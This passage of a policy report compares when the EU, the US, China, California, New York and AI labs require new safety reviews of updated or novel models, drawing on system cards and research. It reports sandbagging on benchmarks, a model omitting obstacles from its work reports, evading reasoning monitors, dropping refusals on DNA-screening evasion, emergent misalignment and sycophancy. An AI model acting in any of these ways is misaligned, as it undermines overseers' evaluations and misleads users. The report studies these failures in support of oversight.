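A model with a novel architecture can still qualify for the lighter review. Suppose a company builds a state-space model that scores below its fully assessed Transformer on every relevant benchmark. The new model qualifies only if the company cannot reasonably foresee that the change in design would materially increase the risk. This is harder to argue for an unfamiliar design than for a fine-tune, and the company must allow a wider safety margin where it is less certain.

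#### What the developer may skip

| Normal requirement | Exemption for a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Independent evaluators test the model before release | None needed for the risk in question |
| Independent evaluators get free access after release, including to a version with minimal safeguards | None needed for the risk in question |
| The developer updates its report on its most capable models every six months | Not needed if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
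| The developer publishes a summary of its report where this is necessary to assess or reduce risk | Not needed |

The developer still has to identify the risks, run its own evaluations, monitor the model after release and report serious incidents. It must also send the AI Office a report explaining how both models meet the conditions.

Skipping outside evaluation could save several weeks, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. But it also removes outside evaluators who might think of a test the developer never ran, which makes the new model more likely to inherit a dangerous ability the developer missed in the reference model.

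#### The benchmark cap

Developers usually release a new flagship model because it is more capable than the last one, so the second condition excludes most flagships from lighter review. The most likely candidates are smaller, cheaper models and fine-tunes for narrow uses. A substantially more capable successor needs a full assessment whether its developer improved it through more post-training or a new architecture, so Appendix 2 gives incremental improvements little advantage over novel designs at the frontier.

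The cap also gives AI developers that want lighter review a reason to seek low test scores, whereas a device maker wants its product to do well in a 510(k) comparison. In discussing the systemic-risk threshold, Yew and colleagues warn that developers could choose benchmarks on which their models look weak, or train models to underperform on them. They cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to perform at a chosen level on a benchmark when a prompt contained a password. The Code requires developers to use strong methods to bring out a model's full abilities, but they apply those methods themselves.

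### Comparison with 510(k)

| Feature | 510(k) | Appendix 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that the products are similar | The FDA, before sale | The developer, which explains its decision to the AI Office |
| Main comparison | At least as safe and effective as the predicate | No more dangerous than the reference model |
| Products accepted because of their date | Devices on sale before May 28, 1976 | Models on the market before July 10, 2025 |
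| A product that got lighter review can serve as the next reference | Yes | Probably not |
| The reference later proves unsafe | Later devices keep their clearance | The developer has six months to find another reference or complete the skipped steps |

Both systems accepted some of their first reference products without a full review. The EU exception is narrower. Developers cannot rely on an old model if they have reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, whereas a device maker may still cite a predicate that has had problems. The Code also compares single versions of models, so the exception seems to cover only versions that were on the market by July 2025. The Commission's broad definition of a model would not extend the exception to a version trained in 2026. As models improve, their benchmark scores will increasingly exceed those of the old versions, which set the upper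 limit for the comparison.

Most predicate recalls come after the FDA has cleared the next device, a problem that 510(k) leaves largely unsolved. The six-month rule addresses this problem for AI models, since under Appendix 2 a problem found with a reference model also affects the models that relied on it. But six months is a long time when millions of people may be using the newer model. If the developer finds that the newer model's own risks are unacceptable, it must act without waiting for the deadline, restricting or withdrawing the model if necessary. However, the developer may not know about those risks, because it skipped the outside tests that could have revealed them.

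#### Whether a model that got lighter review can become a reference

A model released since the Code appeared can serve as a reference only if its developer has "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process." A developer could argue that a similarly safe model meets this requirement, because the developer has done everything the Code required for that model.

The rule on lost references supports a stricter reading. When a reference model loses its status and the developer cannot find another, the developer must complete all "previously exempted" parts of the full process. If those parts belong to the full process, a developer that skipped them has not completed it. Under the Code, readers should also interpret its measures in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, which favors the stricter reading. But the text does not expressly settle the question.

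The answer determines whether small gains can add up across models without a full assessment. Suppose a developer treats a gain of 1 percentage point on a benchmark as negligible. On the stricter reading, it must compare every model with one that went through a full assessment, so no model with lighter review can score more than 1 point above that baseline. On the looser reading, the developer could compare each model with the last, and the tenth could score 10 points above the baseline without any outside evaluation. Models from before the Code are an exception on either reading, because they can serve as baselines without having had a full assessment.

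### When a changed model needs a fresh assessment

Measure 7.6 of the Code requires a developer to update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined its case for considering the risks acceptable. If the developer made the change deliberately and plans to release the changed model, it must finish the updated report and a new full assessment before release, though it may reuse parts of the earlier assessment that are still appropriate. These requirements close most of the large gap that the Commission's broad definition of a model would leave if a developer had to assess each model only once.

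The examples in Measure 7.6 include further post-training, access to additional tools and more computing power while the model is answering. Giving an existing model the ability to run code on a company's network could require a new assessment even if its parameters stay the same, since the tool might make the model much more useful for cyberattacks. A fine-tune that only made the model's answers shorter probably would not. A change in what the model can do or tends to do thus triggers the review, whatever technique produced the change.

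An update can also be necessary when the model has not changed, such as after a serious incident with a similar model or when a better testing method casts doubt on earlier results. In these cases the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish it. The developer must also state in its original report which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its reasoning. Those conditions would reopen the review, whereas a change control plan lists in advance the changes that would not.

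Small changes can count together under Measure 7.6. If ten rounds of post-training each add a little skill at finding software flaws, the tenth may undermine the reasoning in the last report even though it differs little from the ninth. But the developer judges when this has happened, and each updated report becomes the new baseline, much as each new clearance does for a medical device. To help catch gradual change, developers must also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of time or training.

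Even when a model needs a fresh assessment, a regulator does not have to examine it before release. The developer must normally give the AI Office its first report by the time the model goes on the market, and any updates to the report within five business days of approving them internally. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer may send an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days late.

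### Enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce risks or recall a model, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that have not signed the Code must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may face more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

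The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). After incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said on September 11 that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents and how the companies had changed their risk assessments in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

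The Commission does not yet appear to have publicly challenged a developer's claim that its model was similar to a safe reference model. To do so, officials would need the expertise to check the choice of benchmarks, the scores and the significance of any differences in design. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify what developers report about compute and evaluation results.

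## What triggers a new AI review in the United States, China and company policies

A review trigger is an event or measurement that requires a new or fuller review. Current AI rules use three kinds. A lineage trigger depends on what the developer started from. The European Commission, for example, treats a model trained from scratch as new but treats further work on an existing model as part of that model. An input trigger depends on how much compute the developer has used, or how much time has passed, since the last review. A capability trigger depends on how the model performs in tests, regardless of how the developer built it.

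The three can give completely different answers. Suppose a developer has a fully reviewed Transformer and is considering the projects below. The lineage rule requires a new review of any model trained from scratch. The input rule requires one when a project uses at least a tenth of the original training compute, and the capability rule when a model gains at least 5 points on a hacking benchmark. (All the numbers are invented.)

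| Project | Lineage | Input | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune using 0.1% of the original compute; hacking score rises 15 points | No review | No review | Review |
| Further training in twenty languages using 50% of the compute; hacking score unchanged | No review | Review | No review |
| State-space model trained from scratch using 5% of the compute; hacking score 20 points lower | Review | No review | No review |

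Only the capability rule requires a review of the fine-tune, the project most likely to help a criminal. The lineage rule requires one only for the state-space model, the weakest of the three. A regulator worried about hacking would do best with the capability rule, which would also remove the developer's regulatory reason to prefer updates.

Capability triggers have drawbacks, though. Someone has to test every model to find out whether it needs a review, and the test misses any capability it doesn't measure. A company also can't learn the hacking score until it has a model to test, whereas it knows before training begins whether it is starting from scratch and roughly how much compute it will use. The score is probably hardest to predict for a novel architecture.

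### The June 2026 executive order

The main US federal policy uses a capability trigger. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials, then sets the capability threshold and decides which models exceed it and are therefore "covered frontier models."

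The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework with three parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

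The 30 days come before the release to partners, and the order sets no limit on how long the partners may have the model before the public does. If the government took its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for three weeks, the public would wait 51 days.

According to the order, this section does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for developing or releasing a model. The government therefore cannot use the section to forbid a release, but it keeps its powers under other laws.

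The text does not mention architecture, training compute or what a model was built from. A fine-tune, a new version and a state-space model with the same hacking ability would all be covered or all be exempt. If anything, the threshold favors new designs in their early years, when they cannot yet rival the leading models at hacking and so fall below it. The testing process may be less neutral, because officials have to get a model working with their tools before they can score it, and that could take longer for an unusual design. The benchmark is also classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it favors some kinds of model.

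#### What the order leaves open about updates

The order refers to "models" without specifying when a changed model becomes a different one. It also does not specify whether a designation covers later versions, whether each version gets its own 30 days, or whether officials may rely on results from the previous version.

The answers matter because developers release new versions often. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra and rated both at the highest level of its own scale for hacking ability. If each version required 30 days of government access, that access would take up 40% of the interval between them. OpenAI would then have a reason to bundle improvements into fewer releases, as it would under any review that applies equally to every release. If the designation covered later versions without a new test, updates would have an advantage over a new model, and the government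 could miss a dangerous update.

The framework might answer these questions, but the administration declined to make it public after finishing it in early August, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Office of the National Cyber Director still declined to produce key documents in a letter to the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Only the few people who have seen the framework can tell whether it gives updates a lighter review.

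### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding software flaws. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department stopped the release of two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, through export controls rather than the order. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, which Anthropic had unveiled only days earlier, and the company took both offline.

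On June 26 the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version of Mythos (AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026)). Fable 5 became available again on July 1. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said that almost nobody in his field saw a factual basis for the government's action. The Center for American Progress, which strongly criticizes the administration, accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate.

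Also on June 26, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6, saying it was starting with a limited preview for trusted partners at the government's request. About 20 customers had access at first. The company objected to this kind of government access becoming the long-term default. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI published the full safety report the next day, 13 days after the preview began.

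GPT-5.6 had not reached the top level of OpenAI's scale for hacking ability, so a developer could not have predicted the government's request from that scale alone. The framework also did not exist yet. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got access to new models.

These events do not show a preference for either updates or novel architectures. The government held back models it considered dangerous, and those models were successors in established families. But unpredictable delays are hardest on a company whose first product is a novel architecture, because it has no revenue from older models while it waits.

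### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. Its reporting requirement depends on both the amount of computation used in training and the model's relationship to earlier models. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model."

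California requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and explain the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may do this in a system card, the safety report developers commonly publish with a model. The state does not require its approval of the model or a waiting period.

The law requires a report for every new frontier model, but it requires one for an updated model only if the model has been "substantially modified," a term it does not define. Large developers must explain in a published safety framework how they decide whether a modification is substantial. One company could use a rise in benchmark scores as its test and another could use the amount of additional training, and both would comply as long as they described and followed their methods.

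A novel architecture trained from scratch with enough compute always counts as new, so the law's wording gives updates a small advantage. This advantage is unlikely to influence many engineering decisions, because writing a report costs very little compared with training a frontier model. The law mostly doesn't cover companies that fine-tune someone else's model, because a company is a frontier developer only if it uses, or plans to use, enough compute itself to pass the threshold.

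New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to the California law, with the same distinction between new frontier models and substantially modified ones. A developer can therefore probably use one definition of a substantial modification in both states.

OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework on May 28 to explain how its practices align with the California law and the EU's Code of Practice. The company already publishes reports on updates that do not change a model's version number, which appears to be more than a narrow reading of "substantially modified" would require.

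### China's two levels of filing

China has the clearest trigger based on a model's lineage. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and a filing if it offers the public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people. The application goes through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China and then to the national office.

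In China, a service that directly uses a model someone else has already filed needs only to register with the local office, as the national regulator confirmed in a January 2025 announcement. The regulator describes these as services that call a filed model "through an API or other means." An API is a connection through which one program uses another. By the end of 2024, the regulator had completed filings for 302 services, and local offices had registered another 105 applications or features that year.

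Suppose a travel company wants to offer a trip-planning chatbot. If it sends customers' questions to a filed model and displays the answers, it can register locally. If it trains its own model with a novel architecture, it has to assess and file that model. The requirement is less clear if the company fine-tunes a filed model. The word "directly" suggests that local registration covers only unmodified models, so the fine-tuned model would need the same assessment and filing as the novel architecture.

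The full assessment depends on a model's data and output, not on its architecture. A technical document from 2024 called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the risks it lists concern prohibited political content. It also required providers to repeat their own security assessment after important updates but did not define "important." This gives the developer of an existing model some discretion that the developer of a new one lacks, as in California.

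The Chinese system therefore favors building on a filed model over training a new one, whether conventional or novel. It probably influences small companies more than large ones, because a large developer has its own reasons to train a model and can spread the cost of filing over many products.

Registered services must also display the name and filing number of the model they use. This is useful because it records lineage in public. If a filed model had a serious flaw, officials could find the services that depend on it without having to reconstruct the lineage, as researchers had to do for hip implants and surgical mesh.

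### Triggers in company policies

Leading developers also decide for themselves when to reassess a model. Their policies have moved away from fixed amounts of compute and time.

#### Anthropic

In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment in two situations. One was a fourfold increase in "effective compute" since the last assessment. Effective compute adjusts the raw amount for improvements in training methods:

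effective compute = actual compute × gain in efficiency

If Anthropic used 1.5 times as much compute on a design that was three times as efficient, effective compute would rise by a factor of 4.5 and trigger an assessment, whereas the same training run with an ordinary design would not trigger one. Adjusting for efficiency covers new architectures that could match the capability of a larger model while staying under the usual compute threshold. But it requires the developer to estimate the efficiency of its own design.

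The other trigger for a comprehensive assessment was six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from the model. Small updates counted together until the next assessment, so the developer could not avoid one by dividing the work into steps.

Anthropic replaced this arrangement in February 2026. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it also explains how the new model affects the analysis. A model without such an increase in capability would not need a separate explanation, whether it is a modest update or a novel architecture, though the next periodic report should cover it.

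#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires an assessment of every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also covers agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially advance what is possible, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model. Incremental updates and distilled models need a full assessment only if their capability has increased unexpectedly.

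Read literally, OpenAI's policy requires an assessment of every new frontier model, but of an update only after OpenAI notices the unexpected increase. OpenAI relies partly on automated tests, which The Decoder describes as a way to keep up with faster model updates. It can also reopen an assessment when new data appears.

OpenAI's assessment sorts a model's dangerous capabilities into levels. At the High level, a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before release. At the Critical level, a model could create new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development. An internal group reviews the safeguards, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

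#### Google DeepMind

In its first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under the September 2025 version, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

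As at OpenAI, a new model gets an assessment automatically and an update gets one only if it has improved enough. This may not favor updates much, since most are made to improve something. The difference matters more for a change that weakens a safeguard without affecting capability, which could go unassessed under a policy that considers only what the model can do.

### OpenAI's reports on successive versions

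OpenAI published reports on at least eight new models, updates or products between July 9 and November 17, 2026, about one every 19 days on average. The form of the report did not depend consistently on the size of the change.

| 2026 | Release | Report |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Full system card |
| August | Updated GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | Separate card |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | Full system card |
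| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| September 29 | dots, always-on agents that use GPT-6 Astra | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| October 7 | Updated GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Separate card |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Full system card |

Two of the separate cards, including OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), cover models that kept their old version numbers. GPT-6.1 Terra got a new number but appeared in an addendum. Testing reported in an addendum is not necessarily light. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on prompts that try to defeat the safeguards, health advice, false statements and deceptive behavior.

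OpenAI reassessed the dangerous capabilities of the models in its August update, found them at the same levels as in the July versions, and reused the July safeguards. For a time, customers using the company's coding and work products still had the July versions, while other ChatGPT users had the August versions under the same names.

#### Comparing a model with its predecessor

OpenAI also estimated how GPT-5.6 would behave in ordinary use. It took past conversations between users and GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and counted the replies that broke its rules. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that prohibited sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, while prohibited responses on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI concluded that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk.

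That judgment is reasonable for a single version, but five successive increases of 40% would raise the rate from 0.05% to about 0.27%. Only a comparison with a fixed baseline would reveal that drift.

The method does not depend on architecture, because any model that can continue a text conversation can write the replies. But the developer needs a large stock of past conversations, which a company releasing its first model would not have. OpenAI ran the test on Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, but not on Terra or Luna.

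### GPT-6.2 as a worked example

OpenAI did not treat GPT-6.2 Astra as a minor update, although the version number rose by only 0.2. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has its own assessments of biological and chemical, hacking, and AI self-improvement capabilities. According to the results quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models are at the Critical level for hacking and the High level for biology and chemistry. Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

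OpenAI found that new threshold by testing the model again. A rule based on the version number, or on continuity with GPT-6, could have missed it.

Outside evaluators also repeated some tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological threats, received early access on October 26 and delivered its final report on November 13, four days before the release. The table compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's findings as Mowshowitz quotes them and figures from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

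| Test | Change from GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, or whether the model behaves as intended | Similar on most tests; more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work | OpenAI |
| Signs that the model recognizes a test | More | OpenAI |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better in some tests | OpenAI |
| Difficult questions about virology | About 61% correct, roughly 3 points higher | SecureBio |
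| Evading safety checks on DNA orders, with the model's safeguards removed | 69.8%, down from 72.8% | SecureBio |
| Refusing to help evade those checks, with outside filters off | 2.1% in an early variant, down from 100% | SecureBio |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence here against relying on capability alone. GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly worse than its predecessor at evading the checks, so a capability trigger for that risk would not have required a new review. Yet the early variant had almost entirely stopped refusing. In some cases it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which reduced the immediate danger but might still have taught a user the method.

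SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. In the variants with the full set of safeguards, filters outside the model had blocked these requests throughout, so ordinary users could not simply have exploited the early variant's weakness. But OpenAI can turn those filters off for trusted customers, and attackers may find ways around them, so the model's own refusals are valuable as a second safeguard.

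This variant of GPT-6.2 did not match GPT-6 Astra's perfect refusal score, so carrying that score over would have given OpenAI a wrong result. The outside testing took three working weeks, one week less than the EU's Code of Practice generally considers appropriate, but the testers still found the fault in time for OpenAI to correct it.

#### What carries over from GPT-6

The findings above compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6 Astra but do not use Astra's results in place of testing GPT-6.2. The baseline for comparison can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores for earlier models may come from later versions of those models, and that scores in different cards are often not comparable because the tests and grading methods change. OpenAI also dropped two older tests of resistance to hidden malicious instructions because recent models score close to the maximum.

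These changes are reasonable, because comparing two models on the same current test is more accurate than reusing an old score from a different test. But readers cannot use the published cards to measure the total change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2. OpenAI could make this possible by keeping an exact copy of one fully assessed model and running each new test on it as well.

The cards, including those for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, also contain change logs, which list revisions to the report after publication. The GPT-6 Astra log includes a correction to health scores after OpenAI found an error in the test setup, a fuller account of the limits of its alignment tests, and the appendices on later models and products. OpenAI also updated some of the alignment tests and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions, which the log records. These logs show which findings have changed, but they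 don't record every change to the model itself.

Outside testers can supply the common measure that the cards lack. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1 by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same simulated company network, with safeguards against hacking turned off. The institute describes the network as its hardest to date and reports that both Astra models solved it. If a model succeeds in every run of such a test, later updates cannot set off a trigger that requires a higher success rate, however much they improve.

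## Whether a similar design means a similar risk in AI models

Lighter review rests on the assumption that a model built like a reviewed one will behave like it. This assumption is easier to test for AI models than for hip implants, because researchers can make one small change to a model, measure its behavior before and after, and repeat the experiment on many others. In most such experiments, further training on good data left behavior on other subjects about the same, but training on a few thousand bad examples sometimes changed it drastically. Nobody could have predicted which would happen from the model's architecture or size.

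### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment, a broad shift toward harmful behavior after training on a narrow task. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks whose sample answers contained security flaws the user had not requested. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the published paper. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that AI should enslave humans.

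The change was tiny by the measures regulators use. The architecture stayed the same. If each example was 500 tokens long, the set held about 3 million tokens, roughly one six-millionth of the training data for the largest K2-Horizon model. An outside company that made such a fine-tune would fall far below the European Commission's one-third threshold.

Further training alone did not cause the effect. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that it did not appear in control models that Betley's team trained on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes.

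Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions and three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers did not. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

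The good and bad versions of such a fine-tune share GPT-4o's architecture, the same number of examples and the same questions about cars. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have to check the answers in the training data. Subtly wrong answers are the easiest to overlook, and they harmed the model slightly more than absurd ones did.

Training data that is only partly bad can still cause misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers and saw mild misalignment with 25% incorrect answers for health advice and 75% for code. The choice of examples also matters, which a rule based on the amount of data would not account for. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on 5% of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60% with one selection of examples but only 20% with another.

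Other researchers have reproduced the basic result. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 168 prompts from other subjects to test models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports material, and found misalignment rates of 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% respectively.

#### Misbehavior that standard tests miss

Further training can hide emergent misalignment when it appears to repair it. In earlier work, Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on about 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment score fell to 0.1%. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested models trained on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the standard questions but still misbehaved when a prompt contained cues from the insecure-code training, such as an instruction to format the answer as Python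 code.

Mixing good data with bad had a similar result. GPT-4o trained on data with 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When the researchers added the Python instruction to the same questions, the rate rose to 22.3%. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing poison. The model behaved well when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

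One of the original controls, a model trained on insecure code for teaching purposes, had seemed unaffected. But Dubiński and colleagues found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 trained the same way when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

Reviewers who reuse an earlier version's test questions on an update could pass a model with a serious fault. To find it, they would need to know what was in the new training data, which developers' published documents often do not describe well.

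A bank's customer-service records would not resemble the deliberately bad data used in most of these experiments. The risk with ordinary data appears smaller, though not zero. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after a few steps of training on harmless human-written text.

#### Changing behavior without training

Wang and colleagues also broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into about 2.1 million recurring patterns. One, which they named the "toxic persona," was active in every misaligned model they examined. When they artificially increased this pattern's activity in the original GPT-4o, that model also gave misaligned answers, although its parameters had not changed.

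Such a modification uses almost no computing power. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) surveys 48 ways to modify a trained model. It repeats Hacker and Holweg's warning that the EU's one-third test may miss techniques of this kind, which can substantially alter a model's behavior.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

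Researchers have observed emergent misalignment in laboratory experiments, but a small update has also gone wrong in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday, April 27, the company had recognized the problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

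According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Reviewers of the ASR hip faced a similar difficulty, because it combined features that had precedents in a way that was new.

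The company had run several kinds of checks before the release:

| Check | What happened |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of capability and behavior | Results were generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some testers felt that the behavior was slightly off, but sycophancy was not an explicit part of their task |
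| Safety tests that could block a release | These mostly concerned malicious users |
| Test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none in its release process |

The user trial was a weak check on this update because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly by them. If people tend to reward flattery, training would make the model more flattering, and that would improve its trial results.

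OpenAI released the update because its quantitative results were good, despite a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. It had expected the effects to be subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance, but it concluded afterward that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch." It promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, to add tests for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

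A review trigger based on dangerous capabilities would not have applied to this update, because flattering users requires no new capability. OpenAI could easily roll the update back because it had not published GPT-4o's parameters.

### Two copies from one recipe

Even if a developer repeats its own training procedure and changes only the seed, the new model can be noticeably different from the old one. The seed is a random number that can determine the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters.

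*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (Choi, Kang and Ahn, 2026) tested 36 recipes for training a model to recognize false answers, with 59 runs of each, or 2,124 in total. A recipe is everything that determines the result of training except chance, including the starting model, data, settings and software. A run failed if the model's balanced accuracy was below 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5.

In 59 runs of one recipe, based on a language model called RoBERTa-large, most scored about 0.97, but 12 failed, several with scores close to guessing. The average was 0.884, but the recipe almost never produced a model with a score near that.

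A reviewer who tested one copy from this recipe would have about an 80% chance of seeing a good one. If the developer then retrained every month and released each result untested, the chance that all twelve copies released in a year would be good is about 7%.

The number of successful runs needed to rule out a high failure rate follows from a short formula. If a recipe fails with probability *f*, the chance that *N* runs all succeed is

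(1 − *f*)ᴺ

If a training recipe fails one time in ten, it takes 22 runs for the chance of seeing no failures to fall below 10%. Five successes in a row are compatible, at 90% confidence, with a failure rate as high as about 37%. Choi and colleagues examined the documentation of 300 fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and found none that reported how often training failed.

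Retraining on new data adds to the uncertainty. A recipe based on the smaller BERT-base model never failed in 59 runs on questions and answers, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs after researchers adapted it to dialogue.

These results matter most when a developer plans to retrain after review, as under an FDA change control plan, or when a service fine-tunes a separate model for each customer. They matter less when a company tests one model and releases that exact copy. Most of the models in the study were small by current standards, and the failures involved accuracy rather than dangerous behavior. Larger models could fail too. A recipe for training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3-14B to answer the questions itself averaged 0.75, above the bar, but failed in seven of 59 runs. Running a recipe 22 times is practical for a small classifier but would be too expensive for a leading general-purpose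 model.

### What a version number reveals

A version number is a poor guide to a model's abilities and its training. The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, Zero Energy, is a demanding test of hacking ability because its designers did not plant a way in, so a model has to find its own route through a network that has already undergone a security review.

The table combines those results with test results from other sources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports the number of successful runs on Zero Energy. An unrelated fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole attacks, from planning to recovery after mistakes. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives the results for two copies of Anthropic's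 Claude Mythos Preview.

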